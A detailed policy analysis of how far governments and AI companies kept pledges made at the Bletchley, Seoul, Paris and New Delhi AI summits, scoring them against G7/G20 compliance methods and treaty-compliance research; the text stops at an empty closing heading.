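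Leaders set their clearest deadline on the safety of children online, including their use of chatbots. They asked their ministers to meet regularly and to assess progress by the end of 2026. Digital ministers met online on 20 October with the protection of young people on the agenda, according to the Japanese news article *G7 Digital Ministers Issue Chair's Statement on Frontier AI Safety* (Akinai, 2026). The meeting also produced a statement on the security of frontier AI (the most capable models), which included a high-level expert group as one option. The statement did not bind the other ministers because it was a chair's statement.

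Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen gave Évian 72 percent on the digital economy, based on how closely the summit's texts matched goals the analysts had set beforehand. The score does not measure compliance, and the first compliance scores for Évian are not due until 2027.

### The Hiroshima process

The G7's most lasting project on AI began at the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, when leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, in cooperation with the OECD, and to hold its discussions by the end of the year. On 30 October the G7 published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems.

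The governments therefore met their deadline two months early and produced more than they had promised. But the code is voluntary and addressed to developers, so its effect depends on companies. Leaders at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 said they would continue to support putting it into practice.

In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme in which organisations answer a common set of questions about how they follow the code, and it publishes their answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. The answers are self-reported, so taking part does not show that an organisation complies with the code. Outsiders can, however, compare the answers from one year to the next, which few G7 pledges on AI allow.

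### Bletchley Park

The first AI summit, in November 2023, brought together the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Most of the statement describes problems, and the Toronto tests don't count such descriptions as commitments.

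The passages most likely to count as commitments are the four in which the countries "resolve" to do something. They resolved to work together for trustworthy AI, to intensify their cooperation on the risks of frontier AI, to support an international network of safety research, and to sustain a global dialogue and continue research. By using this verb, the countries commit themselves to acting together. However, the pledges are imprecise, because almost any meeting would count as cooperation or dialogue. The pledge to support the research network is the easiest of the four to check.

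The declaration also sets out an agenda that "will focus on" shared scientific understanding and each country's safety policies. The policy part might count as a commitment, but the countries added that their approaches could differ according to national circumstances, so a government could satisfy it with strict regulation or with very little.

The text sets no deadline for any of this. The countries wrote only that they "look forward to meeting again in 2024", which is too weak to be a commitment, although they did meet in Seoul that May.

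A smaller group, without China, talked with ten companies about testing AI models. The outcome was the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement that recognises the importance of governments and developers working together. As with Tony Blair's summary at Gleneagles, the other governments had not negotiated it as a joint commitment.

### The safety report and the network of institutes

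The most substantial product of the summit series is probably the International AI Safety Report, in which an international panel of experts summarises the evidence on advanced AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, the report grew out of the first summit's aim of building a shared understanding of the risks. The Bletchley Declaration does not mention the report by name.

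At the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU discussed the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which had already been published in interim form. They looked forward to the final report ahead of the next summit, in Paris, and resolved to work together on future reports. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces their statement, along with the texts agreed by the leaders of ten countries and the EU.

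The final report, backed by more than 30 countries, came out before the Paris summit. But Wildeford complained in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that the organisers relegated it to a side event and otherwise ignored it. An analyst would count its publication as full compliance, even though the report apparently had little influence on the summit it was meant to inform.

The Seoul leaders also expressed a "shared ambition" to develop an international network for the science of AI safety. Britain had already opened an AI safety institute, and the UK government noted at the time that the United States, Japan and Singapore had followed. The network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, a week after Canada opened its own institute.

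"Ambition" is a weak word, and a strict coder might not count the sentence as a commitment, but the governments carried it out within six months. As in the Hiroshima process, officials had a specific, affordable task that they could complete by themselves. The case also resembles the West German stimulus of 1978 in one respect, since several governments already had or wanted institutes before they signed.

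### Thresholds for severe risk

The Seoul ministers' most demanding plan was to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which an AI model would pose severe risks without safeguards. Their examples were models that could meaningfully help someone build chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. They wanted proposals ready for consideration before the Paris summit, about nine months later.

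The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the ministers' statement as a firm agreement, announcing in its headline points that nations would "work together on thresholds for severe AI risks". The ministers had written only that they "plan to collaborate", "with the ambition of developing proposals".

The statement uses softer verbs on safety than on innovation and inclusivity. In the sections on those two topics, the ministers write several times that they "are committed" to something, such as AI education or access to computing resources for small firms. In the safety section they recognise, acknowledge, encourage and affirm, and they come closest to a promise when they say what they "plan to" do. The difference probably reflects where they disagreed.

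The leaders and officials who met in Paris adopted no thresholds. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments launched there, but does not mention the ministers' plan. Companies had agreed at Seoul to set their own thresholds, which may have made a common standard seem less urgent to governments. That agreement also left each developer to decide what counted as an intolerable risk.

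### The Paris Statement and the two refusals

Most of the Paris Statement describes principles, priorities and initiatives that had already begun. For example, it announces that nine countries "have launched" a platform for AI in the public interest. This does not count as a commitment because a commitment must concern future action, and the other signatories were not among the platform's founders.

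Two passages come closer to being pledges. In one, the signatories say they "will keep addressing" the risks AI poses to the integrity of information and will continue their work on transparency, which is a low-binding promise. In the other, they reaffirm a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel at the United Nations.

The second of these has been carried out. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The scientific panel has also been set up. The General Assembly had already called for both in its Global Digital Compact, so they would probably have gone ahead without the Paris Statement.

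The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris summit declaration. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Vice President J.D. Vance argued there against bureaucracy and central control, and the American delegation repeated the argument in New Delhi a year later, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS.

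A scorer should mark both as "not applicable", as with the American boycott of the G20's Johannesburg summit. The gap matters more for AI because many of the leading developers are American, and a high average for the remaining signatories would be weak evidence of follow-through by the governments best placed to regulate those developers.

The United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused to sign the Paris declaration on AI, both accepted the G7's AI statement at Kananaskis four months later. The G7 text concentrated on prosperity. The two governments were presumably objecting to the content of the Paris text rather than to joint declarations in general.

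### New Delhi and after

The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 has the broadest support but the fewest commitments that can be scored. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists as endorsers 90 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Nolan had counted 88 endorsers when the summit closed.

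The governments "take note of" seven initiatives and publications, including a charter on access to AI and a playbook on infrastructure, and use the word "voluntary" ten times. The closest they come to a commitment is a promise that they "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, with a reminder to respect national sovereignty. The promise has no deadline, and almost any government could claim to have kept it.

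IAPS noted that the declaration, unlike those from Bletchley Park and Seoul, does not mention frontier AI. The plan for thresholds had lapsed without anyone formally abandoning it, much as the G20's standstill on trade barriers ended when leaders did not renew it.

The omission may have made the wide support possible. In New Delhi, the American delegation rejected global governance of AI, yet its government endorsed the text. A declaration that required more of its signatories would probably have lost American support again. The number of endorsers is therefore a poor measure of a declaration's strength.

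Safety has since returned to the agenda. On 9 November 2026 the French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, which describes the risks of frontier models as "inherently global". The Dutch government released it the next day as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*. It is less than a month old, so there is no follow-through to assess.

The next full summit will be in Switzerland. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* reported that the Swiss were aiming for the second quarter of 2027 but had not fixed a date.

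### Marking the AI summits on the Toronto scale

This table applies the Toronto marks to five of the pledges as an illustration. No research group assigned these marks, and each covers the signatories as a whole rather than a single government. The lenient column gives credit for relevant activity, as the Toronto guidelines often do. The marks in the strict column depend on whether governments delivered what they had described.

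| Pledge | Due | What happened | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: support an inclusive network of safety research | No date | Expert report published; institutes linked up, but without China | +1 | 0 |
| Seoul leaders: develop an international network for AI safety science | No date | First meeting in November 2024 | +1 | +1 |
| Seoul ministers: advance further reports on AI risk | Final report expected before Paris | Published in time | +1 | +1 |
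| Seoul ministers: develop proposals on risk thresholds | Before Paris, February 2025 | None in the Paris Statement | 0 | −1 |
| Paris: start a UN dialogue and scientific panel | No date | Panel created; dialogue met in July 2026 | +1 | +1 |
| **Average** | | | **90%** | **70%** |

With only five pledges, changing one mark by one step moves the average by ten points. The choice of pledges matters as much. Adding the New Delhi promise to foster shared understanding would raise both averages, because almost any activity would earn it full marks. Removing the Paris pledge, because the UN had already decided to act, would lower them.

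The marks on individual pledges are more informative than either average. Governments published a report, opened institutes and held meetings, which their own officials could arrange at modest cost. They did not produce the shared thresholds, which would have required them to agree on a limit that some companies or governments might later find inconvenient. A partial mark for the thresholds is defensible, because the ministers promised only to collaborate with the ambition of setting them, and the institutes were studying dangerous capabilities. But under the Toronto manual's main rule, a lack of evidence would earn −1.

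### Who keeps track

The Toronto reports on the G7 and G20 cite AI summits only as evidence for other pledges. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* describes an "accountability deficit", with no framework for tracking a summit's deliverables through to the next summit. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the New Delhi summit and calls for measurable indicators. Civil society groups produced a tracker for the promises companies made at Seoul, as the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records, but governments' promises received less attention.

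The Partnership on AI, a non-profit with more than 150 partner organisations, offered to fill the gap after the New Delhi summit. Its *Building Momentum* promised to track "past and future commitments" and to state clearly what participants had agreed at each summit and how far they had carried it out.

A tracker will need to distinguish government commitments from company commitments, or it could hold 90 governments to promises they never made. The same article credits the New Delhi Declaration with emphasizing real-world usage data and multilingual models, but the published declaration mentions neither. Both come from separate commitments that companies made at the summit, which Nolan and IAPS described.

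In July 2026 the Partnership on AI (2026) announced a Global AI Progress Hub, which will track actions arising from international summits. It will open to the public in spring 2027, more than three years after the Bletchley Park summit. The Partnership invites organisations to document their own actions and progress, and independent assessors will evaluate the data in an annual report. Self-reporting has the same weakness here as in the G8's accountability reports on aid. The hub's usefulness will depend on whether the assessors look for evidence beyond what the organisations supply.

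*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credited the early AI summits with securing concrete commitments from governments and companies, and urged a more formal structure. It recommended that the series "retain its core focus" on advanced AI, with one track mainly for the countries and companies that develop it and another for broader participation.

In a July 2026 follow-up from the Oxford Martin School, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found that the summits had grown in scale and participation but still had informal structures, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat. They argued that these arrangements limit the series' long-term influence on policy, and again recommended two tracks, a more durable secretariat and technical meetings between summits.

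There is a strong case for a separate track on advanced AI, because the New Delhi Declaration dropped the subject. The case for a secretariat is less certain, since the G7 also has no permanent secretariat and its members have averaged 78 percent compliance. A secretariat could have reminded the Seoul ministers that their proposals were due, or at least asked the French hosts to put thresholds on the agenda, but it could not have made the governments agree on what the thresholds should be.

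## Company pledges at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit

At Seoul, 16 companies promised to set their own thresholds for severe risk, while ministers planned to seek shared ones. The companies also promised to publish a document by a fixed date, which makes their pledge easier to check than most government promises on AI.

### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025).

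Each original signatory undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit, which began on 10 February 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies also promised to:

- assess the risks of their most advanced models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and give specific examples;
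- explain how they would keep risks within those thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or by protecting its weights, the learned numbers that anyone who stole them could use to run the model;
- set out what they would do if a model reached a threshold.

The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

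The pledges to produce a framework and to hold back dangerous models would both pass the Toronto tests for a commitment, and their wording is stronger than anything the ministers accepted on safety. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and a company that sets them high enough can keep the promise without holding back a model. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, if they explained the changes publicly.

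Some companies had frameworks before they signed. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*, and an OpenAI vice president said at the signing that OpenAI had adopted one the previous year. Like the aid targets that European governments set before Gleneagles, these frameworks are not evidence of a summit's influence.

### How many companies published a framework

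The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the pledge's 16 original signatories when the deadline passed. It found that ten, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B−, which Anthropic received.

In December 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published frameworks among the 20 signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had published nothing suitable: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two signatories, IBM and Samsung, were borderline. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

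The latest figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. It covers only seven of the signatories, so it gives no new total. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published frameworks, while Mistral and Zhipu had not. All seven had the same status in METR's December list.

| Date | Test | Companies that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
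| February 2025 | Every component of the pledge publicly fulfilled | 6 of 16 | 38% |
| December 2025 | Any framework for severe risks | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| June 2026 | Any framework for severe risks | 5 of 7 | 71% |

The rising percentages do not show that follow-through improved, because the February test was stricter and the June sample consists of prominent developers.

By METR's count, nine of the 11 American signatories had published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries. None of the three Chinese signatories had. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection, said in May 2024 that he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the Paris summit, but 19 months later METR's list still had none from Inflection.

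xAI released only a draft in February 2025 and set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version. It missed that deadline too, according to *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025), but had published a framework by the time of METR's count.

### What the frameworks contain

A safety framework may leave out much of what the company promised to include. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the 12 frameworks. Nine defined thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The promise not to develop or deploy depends on all three, but only the six frameworks from Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had them. By that measure, 30 percent of the 20 signatories had published what they promised, compared with the 60 percent that had published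 any framework.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applied a tougher standard, scoring the same number of frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. They do not measure compliance with the pledges, because the companies never promised to follow those industries' practices. The study also found that a company combining the best practices already in use among its peers would score 54 percent, so the low scores are not simply due to an unrealistic standard.

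More importantly for anyone scoring the pledge, it found that vague wording makes it hard to tell whether companies have kept their commitments. The Seoul signatories had agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". By mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute still found that few of the thresholds were quantitative.

### Late and missing safety reports

The clearest disputes about the companies' conduct concern safety reports. At Seoul, the companies affirmed a commitment to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. Developers usually do this in a model card or system card.

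Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but it had not appeared a week later, according to *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of violating its safety commitments, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

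The lawmakers' complaint was reasonable, but a breach is hard to prove because the Seoul commitments set no date for these reports and Google said it had done the testing. Google's failure to answer whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model is harder to defend, because the signatories had promised to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, "if at all". Google could have satisfied that clause by replying that no outsiders had taken part.

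xAI's case is more serious. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card and did not respond when asked whether one existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. At the signing in Seoul, Hendrycks had said that the commitments established agreement on "basic safety standards".

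The companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model, but they did not say whether giving it to thousands of employees counts as deployment. This omission makes it harder to judge whether OpenAI kept the pledge, because it told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". If such internal use counts, the judgment also depends on whether OpenAI's own earlier tests were enough.

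### Weaker promises to pause

According to the Future of Life Institute, four of the six companies whose frameworks had all three parts have since weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own near a danger threshold. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The institute did not assess the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

In February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause regardless of what others did with a promise only to consider pausing, depending on its competitors. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what rivals do. One of the institute's reviewers said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

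Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to be careful with the letter grades, but it matters less for the changes in wording, because readers can compare the old and new frameworks. Mistral, which received the lowest grade, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, and argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need. That may be a good argument against the grade, but Mistral had still promised to publish a framework.

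Google's February 2025 framework makes the main argument for conditional promises. Google wrote that it might adopt some safeguards only if other developers did too, because those safeguards do much less for society if only one developer adopts them. This is a fair point about risk, since a rival's dangerous model can do the same harm, but the Seoul promise has no exception for cases where competitors don't adopt the same safeguards. Most of Google's main rivals signed it, though DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

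It is less clear whether the new frameworks break the Seoul pledge. The pledge allows companies to revise their approach if they publish their reasons, and to define thresholds using any "relevant risk factors". A company could therefore redefine an intolerable risk as one much greater than rival models already pose, then release a model it could not have released under its old framework. A lenient analyst would find no violation, but the pledge would protect the public much less than it appeared to in 2024.

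There is little evidence on whether companies have kept their promise not to deploy models that are too risky, which is as hard to assess as the G20's pledge against trade barriers. One possible example of restraint is Anthropic's handling of Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public in June 2026. This is consistent with the Seoul promise, but Anthropic had other good reasons to be cautious, including the damage its product might have done. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds, despite its safeguards.

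### The White House promises

Researchers have scored an earlier set of company pledges much more thoroughly than the Seoul pledges. Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments covered testing, sharing information, securing model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, labelling AI-generated content, public reporting, research on societal risks, and using AI to address society's greatest challenges.

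*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the researchers found documents, published by the company itself by the end of 2024, showing that it had done what the indicator described. It scored 0 if the documents did not show this or if the researchers found none.

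Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so 76 percent is respectable but not high. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13.3 percent, or four. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. These percentages include no half credit, so they are not comparable with the Toronto ones.

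Ten of the companies also signed the Seoul commitments, and their White House scores average 63 percent. The eight that had published a Seoul framework by December 2025 average 68 percent, while the two that had not, IBM and Inflection, average 45 percent. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but the figures are consistent with some developers being more reliable than others across different pledges.

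### What public documents can show

The lowest average, 17 percent, was for securing model weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on all three of its indicators, which covered cybersecurity, protection against insider threats and limits on staff access. (One passage in the study gives 22.9 percent, but the company scores it reports imply 17.)

The score shows that the public has almost no way to check this promise, but it does not establish that most of these companies leave their weights unprotected. They had promised to secure the weights, not to publish how, and a detailed account might help a thief. Some of the 16 mostly build products on other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect. Still, companies could disclose more, since at least one company met each of the three indicators.

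Scores based on disclosure can also be too high. The average score for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92 percent, partly because companies that don't make models for generating them automatically got full marks. The average among the eight companies that do was 84 percent. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues chose to credit helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal.

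The promise to publish a Seoul framework avoids most of these problems, because a company that has published nothing by the deadline has broken the promise, whatever safeguards it uses internally. Checking whether a company follows its framework is much harder. The Seoul signatories may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal more sensitive commercial information than the public benefit justifies. They promised to share more with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, but the public cannot see whether they do.

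Outside assessors rely partly on the companies' own accounts. The Future of Life Institute (2025) rated xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", apparently based on xAI's answer to a survey. The following summer xAI did not answer the survey, and the institute rated implementation as "in progress". Meta's rating rose from unclear to substantially implemented in a round when it did answer. These changes may reflect whether the companies answered the survey more than they reflect safety practices.

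### Laws that overtook the pledges

Since 2025, laws have made parts of the Seoul pledge compulsory for some of the companies. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) says that New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, contains similar duties. The Future of Life Institute also cites Illinois's SB 315, which requires independent audits.

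The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the riskiest models can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice or by other means. Those who follow the code must have a framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole code, xAI has signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

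These laws make it hard to credit the Seoul pledge for recent frameworks. For example, xAI (2025) updated its framework on 30 December, two days before the California law took effect, and stated that the document complied with that law. The evidence from February 2025 is a better test of the pledge, because neither the American laws nor the EU's duties for these developers applied yet. The EU had already adopted its AI Act, though, and some companies may have been preparing for it.

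The laws also give companies a reason to make vaguer promises. A company that broke a voluntary framework risked embarrassment, but in California a large developer that ignores its own framework now breaks the law. Anthropic weakened its pause commitment the month after the law took effect. The timing doesn't prove that the law caused the change, and competition is enough to explain it, but future assessments should check whether frameworks become easier to satisfy as they become enforceable.

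Not every signatory faces these duties. The American laws apply to large developers and may not cover smaller ones such as Inflection. In China, developers of public AI services must pass a security assessment before release, but Zhang and colleagues note that the rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophic risks. The Seoul pledge is still a test of voluntary follow-through for companies that no law requires to publish a framework.

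The pledge may also have contributed to the laws. Hendrycks said at the signing that it would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation, and California's law requires the same kind of document that the companies promised, with thresholds and safeguards for catastrophic risks. If lawmakers borrowed the idea from the companies' frameworks, counting compliant signatories would understate the pledge's effect.

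## Using the summit record as a base rate for AI declarations

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is one of very few AI pledges with a fixed date and a count of the signatories that kept it. For most others, a forecaster has to rely on evidence from older summits. The table compares nine pledges. Its cost column is a rough judgement of how much money, political support or freedom of action each one required. A dash means no research group has scored the pledge. The companies' figures are shares of signatories, not Toronto percentages.

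| Pledge | Verb | Number or deadline | Cost | Monitor besides Toronto | Compliance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn 1978, G7: growth and oil prices | Propose, raise | Up to 1% of output; oil by end of 1980 | High | None | 68% (converted) | Nearly all carried out; oil months late |
| Gleneagles 2005, G8: aid | Will lead to an increase | $50 billion a year by 2010 | High | OECD | 61%; renewals 44–83% | About 60% of the increase, after inflation |
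| Washington 2008, G20: trade barriers | Refrain from | 12 months, then renewed | Low for most | WTO, OECD, UNCTAD | 40% or 80% | New barriers within months, but no repeat of the 1930s |
| Seoul 2024, ten countries and the EU: AI safety network | Shared ambition | None | Low | None | – | First meeting within six months |
| Seoul 2024, 27 countries and the EU: risk thresholds | Plan to collaborate | Before February 2025 | High | None | – | No shared thresholds |
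| Seoul 2024, 16 companies, later 20: safety frameworks | Publish | February 2025 | Moderate | METR and other non-profits | 60% published one | 30% had all three main parts |
| Rio 2024, G20: emissions | Recognise a need | 1.5°C | High | UN | 67% | Climate action still short of the goal |
| Kananaskis 2025, G7: minerals roadmap | Develop | End of 2025 | Low | None | 31% | Published on time, criteria left for later |
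| Kananaskis 2025, G7: AI in small firms | Sustain investment | None | Moderate | None | 88% | Not measured |

Governments usually deliver documents, meetings and offices on time. They met their own deadlines for the minerals roadmap, the safety network, the Hiroshima code of conduct, the G7's work plan on AI and energy, and the international report on AI safety. The risk thresholds are the only exception among the AI pledges.

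The scores for aid and emissions were too high given the results, and those for Bonn and the minerals roadmap were too low. A forecaster therefore can't correct the scores by lowering them all by the same amount.

Promises also tend to fade without anyone openly breaking them. G20 leaders let the trade standstill expire, ministers stopped mentioning the thresholds, and four AI companies softened their promises to pause. The pattern is less likely to be a coincidence because it appears among leaders, ministers and companies.

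Other apparent lessons rest on one or two cases. The Bonn pledge is the only demanding one in the table that governments carried out almost in full. It was an exchange of favours, and each government had allies inside the others. The aid and trade pledges had the best independent monitoring, yet members broke both. Monitoring may still have helped, since nobody knows how members would have behaved without it.

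### Arguments for and against the comparison

Nearly all the governments that matter most for AI policy are in the G7 or G20. They would carry out an AI pledge through the same budgets, parliaments and ministries as any other pledge, and they would likewise face no legal penalty for breaking it. There is also more evidence from the older summits, since Toronto analysts have scored 447 G20 assessments and several hundred G7 pledges, while the four AI summits have produced only a handful of pledges that anyone could score.

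The AI summits are less like the G7 in membership and timing. Ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, while the G7 scores cover eight members. Compliance is lower in the more varied G20, where members were scored as fully complying with the Rio pledges in only half of cases. G7 leaders meet every year, but the gaps between AI summits have grown from about six months to nine and then twelve. The next gap will be 16 months, because the fifth summit is scheduled for 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). If a government ignores a New Delhi pledge, others will have to wait longer to raise the matter at a summit. The Global Network Initiative also noted that the declaration created no mechanism for tracking voluntary commitments.

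The G7 and G20 scores don't cover promises by companies. The Seoul frameworks and the White House commitments are a better reference class for those, despite their short history.

The scored pledges are also a favourable sample, because Toronto analysts choose pledges partly for their feasibility and often mark them leniently. None of the seven scored G7 pledges on AI involved restraining developers, so there is no scored AI precedent for forecasting whether governments will make companies hold back a dangerous model. The closest equivalent is probably the trade standstill, also a promise of restraint, which most members broke within a few years.

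Most of these differences suggest that AI pledges will have lower compliance than the summit average. The summit record is a fair guide for undemanding pledges but closer to an upper limit for demanding ones.

### High compliance and shallow promises

Governments choose what to promise before any analyst chooses which pledges to score. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, examined how governments' choice affects the study of treaties. They were responding to what they called the "managerial school", scholars who had found that states mostly comply with treaties despite little enforcement. These scholars blamed breaches on ambiguous texts, weak administrations and unforeseen social or economic change, and concluded that consultation, technical help and openness work better than punishment.

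Downs and colleagues compared this reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends 15 concerts there and 15 in a district that made no cuts, counts equally few mistakes in both, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But orchestras with less time to rehearse may have switched to easier music, so she would first have to allow for the difficulty of each piece. Governments likewise avoid promises they expect to break, so high compliance may mean only that they promised little.

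Musical difficulty corresponds to what Downs and colleagues called the depth of cooperation, which is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They gave the example of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 percent and are considering equal cuts. Each does best if it cheats while the other complies, and as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement. A country will comply only if it would lose more from the punishment, a period of renewed high tariffs, than it would gain by cheating.

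In their numerical example, the threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a 5 percent tariff cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. If governments are in this kind of situation and cannot punish one another, only shallow agreements will last.

The historical evidence they gathered mostly fits. The SALT II arms treaty allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent, and most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol came before countries ratified it. As trade rules became stricter, governments also made it easier to retaliate against violators. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was unusually ambitious but had no effective enforcement, and American aircraft carriers and Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded their permitted or announced sizes.

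In much of the summit record, compliance seems to be higher when pledges are easier. The G7 received perfect scores on border controls, and Burton found lower compliance at more ambitious summits. The scored AI pledges were also mostly easy, so their 91 percent average may not hold for harder ones.

The argument also affects comparisons over time. IAPS noted that the voluntary commitments companies made in New Delhi focused much less on severe risks than their Seoul commitments. If companies keep all the New Delhi commitments, their record will appear to improve even though they promised less.

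### Promising more than anyone expects

Governments can also promise too much. As von Furstenberg argued in *Performance Measurement under Rational International Overpromising Regimes* (2008), parties to international agreements habitually promise somewhat more than anyone expects them to deliver. The habit persists because it is predictable and, up to a point, productive. It can also be part of a lasting strategy for winning elections.

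To measure performance under these conditions, von Furstenberg used a regression to estimate how much countries with given social and economic characteristics tend to overpromise. Subtracting that amount from the official target gives the result an informed observer should have expected. Suppose a government promises to cut emissions by 20 percent, and similar governments usually fall eight points short. If it cuts them by 14 percent, it misses its target by six points but beats the expected 12 percent by two. Von Furstenberg applied the method to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

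A forecaster can therefore predict separately whether a pledge will be met in full and whether it will be followed by a large change. In 2005, someone who knew the early summit scores, which averaged about a third of the promised change, should have given the G8 a low chance of reaching the full $50 billion, but could still have correctly expected a large increase in aid. Treating the missed target as a complete failure would have hidden that increase.

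Overpromising and shallow promises probably occur in different pledges. A vague pledge to cooperate is easy to keep because it requires almost nothing of a government. A large target due in five years brings a government praise now and leaves most of the cost to its successors. AI summits have so far produced mostly vague pledges.

### Replies to the two arguments

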